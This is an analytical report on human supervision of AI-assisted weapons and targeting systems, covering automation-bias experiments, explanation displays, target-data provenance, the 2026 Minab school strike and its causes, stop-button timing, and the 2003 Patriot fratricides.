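The evidence for showing people a list of possible labels is mixed. Zhang and colleagues asked 600 people to label photographs with no help, with a classifier's first choice and its score, with its ten best choices and their scores, or with a prediction set, which is a list that grows when the classifier is less certain. The algorithm sets the list's length so that it contains the right label in 95% of cases under the conditions of the original test. Participants with any of the three aids labelled about ten of 16 pictures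 correctly, compared with seven for those without help. But in one group of badly degraded pictures that were hard for the classifier, people who saw only its first choice were right 17% of the time, compared with 24% for those without help. Accuracy was 36% with ten choices and 45% with prediction sets. In another group of pictures, where the prediction sets averaged 91 labels, people who saw the sets did no better than those without help.

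*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), an experiment with 450 people, also found that sets that grow with uncertainty worked better than lists of fixed length. A weapon's classifier would have far fewer labels than the 1,000 in Zhang's experiment, so a set might contain only two or three. An operator could read a set that short during a dive, and "armoured vehicle or tractor" gives them something specific to check.

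Simply adding the AI's second choice may achieve less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI's top two answers to questions on which it was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Sharkey warns in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that people given a ranked list of targets to attack will tend to accept the top entry unless they have time and attention to deliberate. The top entry is also only the best of the targets the machine found, and every target on the list may be unlawful.

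A single confidence score merges different kinds of doubt. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, distinguishes four. The evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object nearby, several sources may conflict, or the object may not be on the system's list of possible identities. An operator would need to respond differently to each. A closer look may resolve imprecise evidence, and waiting for two vehicles to move apart may show which one the evidence belongs to. If the object is not on the list, comparing the listed labels won't identify it.

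Showing each source's identification separately may not help operators catch errors, even when the sources conflict. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a similar display with 240 people who judged used-car prices with an AI's help. The AI assessed each car once from its photographs and once from its specifications, then combined the two assessments into advice. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate assessments. The advice was right in 75% of cases, whether or not the assessments agreed. When they agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that participants rejected from 37.5% to 25%. Showing them made no difference when they conflicted.

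Agreement between a drone's daylight and thermal cameras could mislead an operator in the same way. If engineers trained both cameras' classifiers on pictures of the same few vehicles, both may mistake the same tractor for a tank. The earlier drone's rule that the score must stay above 0.90 for 30 pictures in a row has a similar weakness, because repeated pictures of the same tractor are not independent checks.

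### The Tomahawk experiment

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that commanders could redirect in flight. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain studied how decision-support software should help a human controller choose which missile to send to a new target. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes their experiment with 64 engineering students and a paper mock-up of the display.

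The mock-up was a table with missiles down the side and targets across the top. It showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each one. Each student solved one problem with this table alone and another with the software's recommendations added. These appeared as circles whose shading ranked three possible missiles. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the software could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

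The recommendations made students significantly faster but had no significant effect on accuracy overall. Students chose wrongly significantly more often when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, so a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 40 experiments if the quality of the advice had no effect). Cummings and Guerlain accept that this does not prove the wrong advice caused the additional errors. The problems with wrong advice also required students to weigh an extra piece of intelligence, so those problems may have been harder regardless of the advice.

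The team dropped the recommendations from its next prototype but kept the software that ruled out unsuitable missiles. Checking fuel and warheads follows fixed rules, and a controller could not do it by hand for a strike of up to 128 missiles. But choosing the best missile may depend on facts that the software lacks. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder that also supports dropping the recommendations. Compared with unaided pilots, those who had a computer's advice on dealing with ice on the aircraft did better when the advice was accurate and worse when it was not. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that displays show the situation without recommending an action unless the computer's advice is perfectly reliable.

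In the later debate on autonomous weapons, Sharkey cites the Tomahawk result as evidence that it is unacceptable for a machine to select a target and a person merely to approve it. The experiment supports that claim only weakly, because the students chose freely among several missiles, which is closer to an arrangement Sharkey considers potentially acceptable, and nobody asked them whether the target was lawful.

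### The West Point experiment

Military training might make people less inclined to follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, and all were aged 25 or under with some university education.

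Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and some rounds had none. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could verify the answer themselves.

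Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials analysed, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets were therefore less than half as prone to this form of automation bias. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, doing so in about 45% of the trials analysed.

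The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. A short statement about testing can therefore influence trained users, but it did not help the cadets, because the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other.

Military training may not explain all of the gap between the groups. In untimed practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but that may not fully correct for the public having barely learned the task. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar.

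The task also differed from supervising a weapon because participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an operator often sees the machine's label at the same moment as the picture. The survey took a median of 12 minutes and put nobody in danger, so it did not reproduce combat. It also could not measure failures to act when a machine raises no alarm. Training does not remove the influence of a display. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

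### Explanations and wrong answers

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing why a system produced a particular output. For a picture, the explanation is usually a highlight over the regions that most affected the label. Software can find these regions by covering one small patch at a time across the picture, rerunning the classifier and recording how far the score falls. The explanation can also be a stated reason, such as "tracked vehicle with a gun barrel".

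Highlights and stated reasons may both look reasonable when the label is wrong. If a classifier mistakes a tractor's exhaust pipe for a gun, the highlight will fall on the pipe, where an operator would expect a gun to be. Stated reasons can also be false. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Lakkaraju and Bastani showing that plausible but incorrect reasons can manipulate trust.

Supporters of explanations hope operators will notice bad reasons and reject the label. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave some participants written explanations, which raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Overall accuracy improved, but only because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Some of the agent transparency experiments described earlier had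 better results.

In other studies, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, saw an AI's prediction and then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation, while their average confidence rose significantly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a finding that longer explanations increased people's confidence in an AI's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

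Expertise offers some protection against an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied decisions about tutoring and found that wrong suggestions misled people whether the AI gave only a label or added written reasoning or highlighted text. When it gave only a label, tutors went wrong on 66% of the questions the AI had got wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed because they described the AI's reasoning without adding evidence about the car. They cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they studied the model instead of the case. On a weapon display, a highlight could draw the operator's attention to the exhaust pipe and away from the plough behind the tractor.

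### Explanations for operators and engineers

Operators need explanations that they can check against the scene in a few seconds. If the display shows "Armoured vehicle, not tractor, because of a gun barrel here" with an enlarged picture of the supposed barrel, the operator can check whether it is one. Coloured highlighting over the whole vehicle gives them nothing specific to check. Warnings about the system's limits may also help. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations of where and why an AI might fail improved people's decisions more than general accounts of its reasoning. A drone might display a warning that its classifier was never tested in snow. If snow is forecast, the operator should receive that warning before launch.

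These suggestions rest on research with prices, questions and medical images, so designers would still have to measure the rate of correct rejections with operators and moving weapons. An explanation that does not raise that rate takes up screen space without helping, even if operators like it. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to make AI understandable add complexity, which can compromise human control. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, similarly argues that rules requiring explainability should be judged by whether they support human judgment, because some only demonstrate control on paper.

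Engineers investigating a fault have time to use explanations that would be useless to an operator during a dive. They can compare the highlighted areas in images of hundreds of misclassified tractors and may find that most fall on exhaust pipes. They can then test this by digitally removing the pipe and running the classifier again. If the score for "armoured vehicle" falls sharply, they have found a cause and can add suitable pictures to the training data. Mishra and colleagues note that most methods for explaining systems with several kinds of input were built for developers, and that researchers rarely test them on the people who use the output.

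The drone does not have to produce these explanations in flight. Engineers can generate them later from the stored picture and the exact version of the classifier that processed it. If the screen showed the operator a highlight or a reason during the attack, the system has to save that separately, because engineers cannot reconstruct the operator's view from the picture and classifier. An explanation of a label will not show that the target list was out of date.

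## Showing where target data came from and how old it is

A target list goes out of date when something changes on the ground and nobody edits the list. The operator can't see this on the screen unless the designers have kept the date attached to the data. A map symbol for "enemy naval facility" looks the same whether an analyst confirmed it yesterday or drew it in 2013. A better layout or confidence score won't help when the display receives only the label.

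Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when someone collected it and how people or software changed it afterwards. It matters even for a weapon with its own camera. The drone in the earlier example sees the vehicles below it in near-real time, but the boundary of its search area comes from storage. So does its no-strike list, which names protected sites such as hospitals and schools. Suppose a clinic opened last year in a former barracks inside the search area. The screen shows "No protected sites" because the list has no entry for that area, but the operator takes it to mean that someone has looked. "No protected sites listed; list last revised 14 months ago" takes up more room, but it gives the operator a reason to ask before launch whether the list is still accurate.

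### The fields in a target entry

The table shows what a database entry for a single building, here an imaginary warehouse, could carry besides its label and coordinates.

| Field | Example | Likely mistake if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the identification | One analyst's reading of a 2014 satellite image | Users assume that several sources agree |
| Date of the latest image | June 2021 | Users take the date of the last software update for the date of the picture |
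| Last human review | January 2026; the reviewer looked at no new images | A routine sign-off passes for a fresh check |
| Conflicting reports | A 2022 note describes market stalls at the door | The disagreement stays in whatever system the note's author used |

The dates need separate fields because any one of them can be recent while the others are old. In this entry the newest date is January 2026, but the judgement that the warehouse is military is based on a picture from 2014. If the screen has room for only one date, it should show the oldest one that the identification depends on.

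The RoboLeader experiment with hour-old reports suggested that showing only a date may not be enough. A note such as "No image since 2021, and one report of civilian use" gives a planner something to follow up.

### What fusion removes

Data fusion combines several reports about the same object into one estimate, which the screen shows as one symbol. This spares the user from comparing dozens of feeds, but it can also strip out every field in the table.

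Suppose the software starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the warehouse is military. Three databases list it as military, and each listing is four times as likely for a military warehouse as for a civilian one. If the listings are independent, the software multiplies the odds by four for each listing and gets 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if two of the databases copied their entries from the third, the three listings are only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

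The age of the data lowers the figure further. If 3% of such buildings change from military to civilian use each year, the chance that a given one is still military after ten years is 0.97 to the power of ten, or about 74%. Multiplying 80% by 74% gives 59%, but the symbol on the screen still represents 98%.

Fusion can also hide a dissenting report. If the note about market stalls is four times as likely to be written about a civilian warehouse, it cuts the odds from 64:1 to 16:1, which is still a 94% probability. The symbol stays the same colour, so nobody looking at it can tell that an analyst disagreed.

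The figures are invented, but the remedy doesn't depend on them. The software can link each symbol to the reports behind it, count copies of the same report only once, and mark any symbol whose sources conflict. The links should appear on the screens of the people who build the target list and approve the mission, because they have time to open them and an operator with 15 seconds does not.

### The school in Minab

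On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The intended target was a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, published in March, cites two sources who described the preliminary findings of the US military's inquiry. They said US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

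The school building had once been part of the base. It was converted more than a decade before the attack, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Satellite images show that the school and the base shared one site in 2013, and that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 apparently show people playing in the yard. CNN reported these details in July, and 袁 (2026) summarises them for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. The school also had a public website, which The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes.

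At least one US intelligence analyst noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst noted it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the authoritative target database, and the note never reached commanders. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who developed targets did not know.

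Reviewers looked at the school several times without correcting the database, according to The Decoder. US Senator Kaine complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). A field showing the date of the last human review might therefore have made matters worse by putting a recent date on an old mistake. The field is useful only if it also lists what the reviewer examined.

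The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old, which dates it to around 2019. The fence and the separate entrance were there by 2016. If both reports are right, the imagery already showed the change, and the label "military" was older than the imagery attached to it. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, dolos suggests that the whole compound probably had a single database number and several aim points, and that the one on the future school stayed in the war plans after the building changed hands. This is a commentator's conjecture, but it fits the known facts and is a reason to attach provenance to each building instead of each base.

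### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Senior commanders knew that much of the data was old. Three sources told CNN that officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The commanders put the targets on the strike list anyway, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. These alerts were part of the software staff use to develop targets (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*), so nobody had to search for them.

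袁 adds that both MIDB and MARS showed that information on the Iranian targets needed updating before use. The Pentagon was pressing for targets, and analysts first updated information on those that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They did not update many lower-priority sites, including the one in Minab. That order is easy to defend as a way to protect troops, but it meant that a fixed site in a town, where a mistake could kill many civilians, got less attention than a launcher in the desert.

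A warning on so many entries does little to single out the dangerous one. It would have looked much the same on a school as on a missile depot unchanged for ten years. If someone had connected the analyst's tool to the database, a conflict field would have been more specific, because it would have held the 2019 remark.

Other safeguards were weak or optional. US doctrine includes target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but commanders need not request it. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war but that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it was unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Wes Bryant, who worked until 2025 at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told The Intercept (2026) that first images and intelligence on a target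 are "just the start" of a targeter's work. The no-strike list might also have caught the error, but Bryant told the Associated Press that people at the center knew the list was out of date, and that cuts under Hegseth stopped the center's work on updating it.

### The strike and the dead

The provincial governor said the missiles hit at around 10:45 in the morning (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It was a school day, and the Associated Press found that staff had heard about bombing in Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children. Accounts of the weapons differ slightly. The incident file from Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths, lists at least two missiles hitting the school and a pharmacy next door. The Business Standard's article reports at least one American Tomahawk among the weapons that struck the wider cluster of buildings, and signs of at least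 seven explosions.

Estimates of the dead run from 157 to about 180. The lowest figure is the best documented, because Airwars identified all 157 people by name (123 children and 34 adults). Airwars's upper estimate is 168. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report gives at least 175. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's July report for CNN, gives Iranian state media's count as 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in all. But the Associated Press gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead. The number 168 seems to have changed from a total into a count of children, or the reverse, and a reader who sees only "168" can't tell which is right. Reuters (2026) quotes an Iranian ambassador's figure of 150 students, which is also higher than the number of children Airwars could name.

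### Human error or reliance on AI

The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program. Palantir, which makes Maven, had built Anthropic's language model Claude into it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, and that the program cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can also suggest and rank targets.

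US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Decoder reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports do not establish that either Claude or Maven proposed the school as a target.

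Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, thought it unlikely. They said the Guard compound was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and probably came from a list Central Command had built over decades. The military was mostly using AI to find moving or unknown targets. People had overlooked changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The sources argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed it.

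That last argument shows what AI could have found if someone had pointed it at the site, but little about how the military used it. By Albergotti's own account, the military already had software that could compare satellite images for changes, but reviewers sent it a target only if they had noticed something odd. Nobody is known to have asked for a comparison of Minab. Albergotti also writes that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target, which is hard to reconcile with CNN's later account of the alerts.

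In September Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), investigators found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline greatly overstates this, since the text lists AI as one of four causes. The finding still deserves more weight than Albergotti's March account, because Bloomberg's sources took part in the review and Albergotti wrote before the investigators had submitted anything.

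The two readings are compatible. Recent software didn't cause people to leave the entry uncorrected for years, but reliance on AI may explain why nobody caught the mistake in the final days. Staff may have assumed that a target on Maven's screen had already been checked, which would be automation bias of the kind the earlier experiments measured. Or Maven may have produced strike plans faster than people could verify them. Erfan's summary doesn't establish which happened. The difference matters to designers because displaying the data's age might help with the first problem but would do little about the second.

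Pace alone is a weak excuse for not rechecking the opening day's targets, because many had been on file for years. If an analyst needs an hour to recheck a fixed site, 1,000 sites would take 125 eight-hour shifts. The hour is a guess, but a command that draws on thousands of intelligence staff could do that work if it started a few weeks early. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

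### An unreleased inquiry and a revised Maven

The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March. Cohen reports that the investigating officer's findings reached Central Command in April and went no further. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). On 22 September the Pentagon had still not published the findings, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month, according to the Associated Press.

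The delay has kept corrections from people who could use them. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the inquiry's interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from them. The military also had not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. A US official disputed that this was an omission, telling CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage.

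The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike and added more open sources, which show civilian activity around a target and would probably have been enough to reveal it in Minab.

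The usefulness of the flags will depend on how many there are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets are actually civilian, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the rest. Analysts have about 59 sites to examine by hand, which is manageable even though most of the flags are false. The software misses the tenth civilian site, which remains a planned target, and people may check it less carefully than they would have without the software.

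Maven also can't correct the authoritative databases. When it flags a building as a possible school, the MIDB entry remains "military" until a person changes it, and anyone who uses MIDB through another program still sees the old label. The analyst's 2019 remark didn't reach the database either, because it was in a tool with no link to it. To fix this, a flag would have to open a task for the entry's owner and stay visible to everyone who uses the entry until the owner accepted or rejected the flag.

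### How far the case carries over to autonomous weapons

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The term "semi-autonomous" overstates the machines' role. Maven is a decision-support system, people approved the strikes, and the missiles flew to coordinates that people had given them. The case provides no evidence about how often a weapon's own classifier mistakes a civilian object for a military one, or about whether an operator with live video would have stopped the attack. An autonomous weapon with a camera might even have avoided the school, since the sky over Minab was clear and parents were arriving at the gate, but only if it could recognise a school and was programmed to turn away from one.

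The dependence on stored data does carry over to autonomous weapons. A commander might order a drone to attack any military vehicle inside a naval base and load the base's boundary from a database. If the boundary dates from 2013, the school's car park lies inside it. Even if the camera works perfectly and the classifier is well calibrated, the drone will treat a truck at the school gate as being in the permitted area. Lawfare points out that AI turns bad data into bad results at unprecedented speed and scale. With autonomous weapons, one wrong boundary could go out to every drone in a launch, and no person would look at the individual targets afterwards.

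So the check has to come before launch. Designers could give each boundary and no-strike list an expiry date. After that date, the weapon would reject the data until a named person had compared it with a recent image. This block would be harder to bypass than the alerts that commanders overrode before Minab. But commanders would still face the pressure that led them to override those alerts, and hurried staff could renew the date without looking at the image. The software can make that harder by requiring the image and its collection date before it accepts the renewal.

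## Alerts, time limits and supervising several weapons

Checking a boundary or no-strike list before launch cannot catch a change that happens afterwards, and a warning about such a change helps only if there is still time to act on it. If an observer reports before launch that a bus is heading for the target area, the commander can wait for it to pass. If the report arrives early in the drone's dive, the operator can still stop the attack, but two seconds before impact it is too late.

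### Seven steps to stopping an attack

Designers can test whether a stop button will work by adding up the time each step takes. In the earlier example, the drone dives for 20 seconds. Suppose a bus turns a corner into the blast area six seconds into the dive, while the operator is watching another drone. That leaves 14 seconds before impact. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Seconds | Total so far |
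|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The drone's software registers a vehicle in the blast area | 1 | 1 |
| Alert | The warning and the picture reach the operator's screen | 2 | 3 |
| Noticing | The operator looks away from the other drone | 3 | 6 |
| Understanding | The operator recognises a bus and sees that it will still be there at impact | 4 | 10 |
| Decision | The operator decides to stop the attack and presses the button | 2 | 12 |
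| Command delay | The stop command travels to the drone | 1 | 13 |
| Weapon's response | The drone steers clear | 2 | 15 |

The button worked, but the operator pressed it two seconds before the strike, and the drone needed three to steer clear. If the operator had already been watching this drone, noticing might have taken one second, and the drone would have steered clear with a second to spare. That margin is too thin to rely on, because a design based on average times will fail when the operator is tired or the link is slow. Longo warns that operators can keep formal responsibility for a system after losing the practical means to interrupt it, as happened here.

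A faster radio link would help a little, but the operator's own steps take up nine of the 15 seconds. An earlier alert could save more time, and the software could have given one if it had tracked the bus along the road to the corner. Earlier alerts would also mean more false ones, since many vehicles on that road will turn off elsewhere. The designer could also make the drone break off the attack by itself when an unidentified vehicle enters the blast area. That takes three seconds in this example and needs no operator, but the drone would abandon some lawful attacks, and an enemy who knew the rule could park civilian cars beside its tanks.

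### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

How much a late decision matters depends on what the weapon does in the meantime. The table compares three arrangements. A weapon that waits for approval is not autonomous, but many weapons can switch between the first two arrangements.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | What the display must show |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon waits for approval | No attack | The evidence for the target, the age of the picture and how long an approval stays valid |
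| The weapon proceeds unless stopped | The attack goes ahead | An alert as soon as the weapon picks a target, the current picture, a countdown to the last useful moment to stop, and confirmation that a stop command has worked |
| The operator only sets limits beforehand | The attack goes ahead within the limits | Before launch, the permitted area on a recent image, the target types and their look-alikes, the time limit, and what the weapon will do if it meets something unexpected |

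Requiring approval is the safest of the three arrangements when the operator is slow, but an approval can go out of date. If an operator had approved the drone's attack at the start of its dive, the approval would have been right for the first six seconds and wrong after that. A weapon that takes time to reach its target therefore needs a veto as well as an approval. Puscas notes that an interface allows people to step in when events overturn the plan. Limits set beforehand include neither an approval nor a veto, so they give up that ability.

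Requiring approval does not give an operator time to think. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran after repeated warnings that cruise missiles were coming. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, report that the short-range radar gave the operator about ten seconds to interpret the data. The operator tried to contact superiors for authorisation, could not reach them, and fired. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to meet the criteria for automatic engagement. If so, the system would not have fired at the airliner without the operator's command.

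### Boredom, false alarms and rare failures

Noticing is the hardest step to predict, because it depends on what the operator has been doing for the past several hours. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot air-defence system since the late 1970s, quotes the question in *Patriot Wars* and answers that nobody should expect people to stay highly alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens.

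Giving bored operators more to do is only a partial remedy. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review, reports that people perform worse under both very low and very high workloads, and that each alert and task switch adds to the load. Alerts that keep an operator awake during a quiet shift may overwhelm the same operator when an attack begins.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. The detector in the earlier example raised 67 alarms, of which 49 were false. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right almost three times out of four, and each harmless dismissal would strengthen the habit. Designers can raise the threshold for an alarm, but then the detector misses more real cases. They can also reserve sounds and flashing for alerts that need action before a deadline, and show the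 rest only as marks on the map.

Very reliable automation causes the opposite problem, because operators who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them. Suppose a system picks the wrong target in 1 of every 20 attacks and operators catch 80% of these mistakes, leaving 10 uncaught per 1,000 attacks. Engineers then reduce the error rate to 1 in 200 and expect 1 uncaught mistake per 1,000 attacks, assuming operators still catch 80%. If operators now catch only 10%, the rate is 4.5 per 1,000. The improved system is still safer than the original, but its rate of uncaught mistakes is more than four times what the engineers expected.

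The percentages are invented, but Hawley describes the mechanism from experience. Operators become complacent after long periods without error. When something goes wrong, they are slower to detect it, need longer to work out what is happening, and have lost some of the skill to correct it. Training on difficult cases helps, but the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are hard to reproduce in simulators.

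### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one partly by how it flies and shows the crew a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. The US Army used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle every step.

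On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

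The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado matched those criteria. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, but its crew got no cockpit warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The investigators thought that picture would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

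Waiting would probably have helped too, since the inquiry found that the software was likely to have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Bode and Watts argue that human control over such weapons has become meaningless, partly because operators have only seconds to object. In this case the crew had a minute but lacked a reason to use it. A display that listed the criteria behind the symbol, or showed how long the crew could safely hold fire, might have given them a reason to wait.

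After the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before each shot. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, later traced to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten. A useful screen would have shown each battery's mode and warned that bringing the launchers to ready would launch a missile.

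The official account differs from Hawley's. According to a US Central Command summary reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Their matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not explain how operators confused a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley, who worked on the Army's later study of the human errors involved, does explain it. In both accounts, the crews were using the same kind of radar and software, so their reports were not independent.

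The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success at its main task. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile, and some 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, an error rate of one in a million would put three false symbols on the screens. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, did not fit those conditions well, and it called for more operator control and for changes to software, displays and training.

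After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. It did not make training much longer, and similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events did not go as planned. The screens took longer to change. Defense News' *Raytheon’s new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less ‘Pong’* (2018) described a new display as the system's first new look in decades.

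### How many weapons one person can supervise

In the bus example, the operator lost time because they also had to watch a second drone. Engineers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) traces the measure to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to bring its performance back up.

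Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

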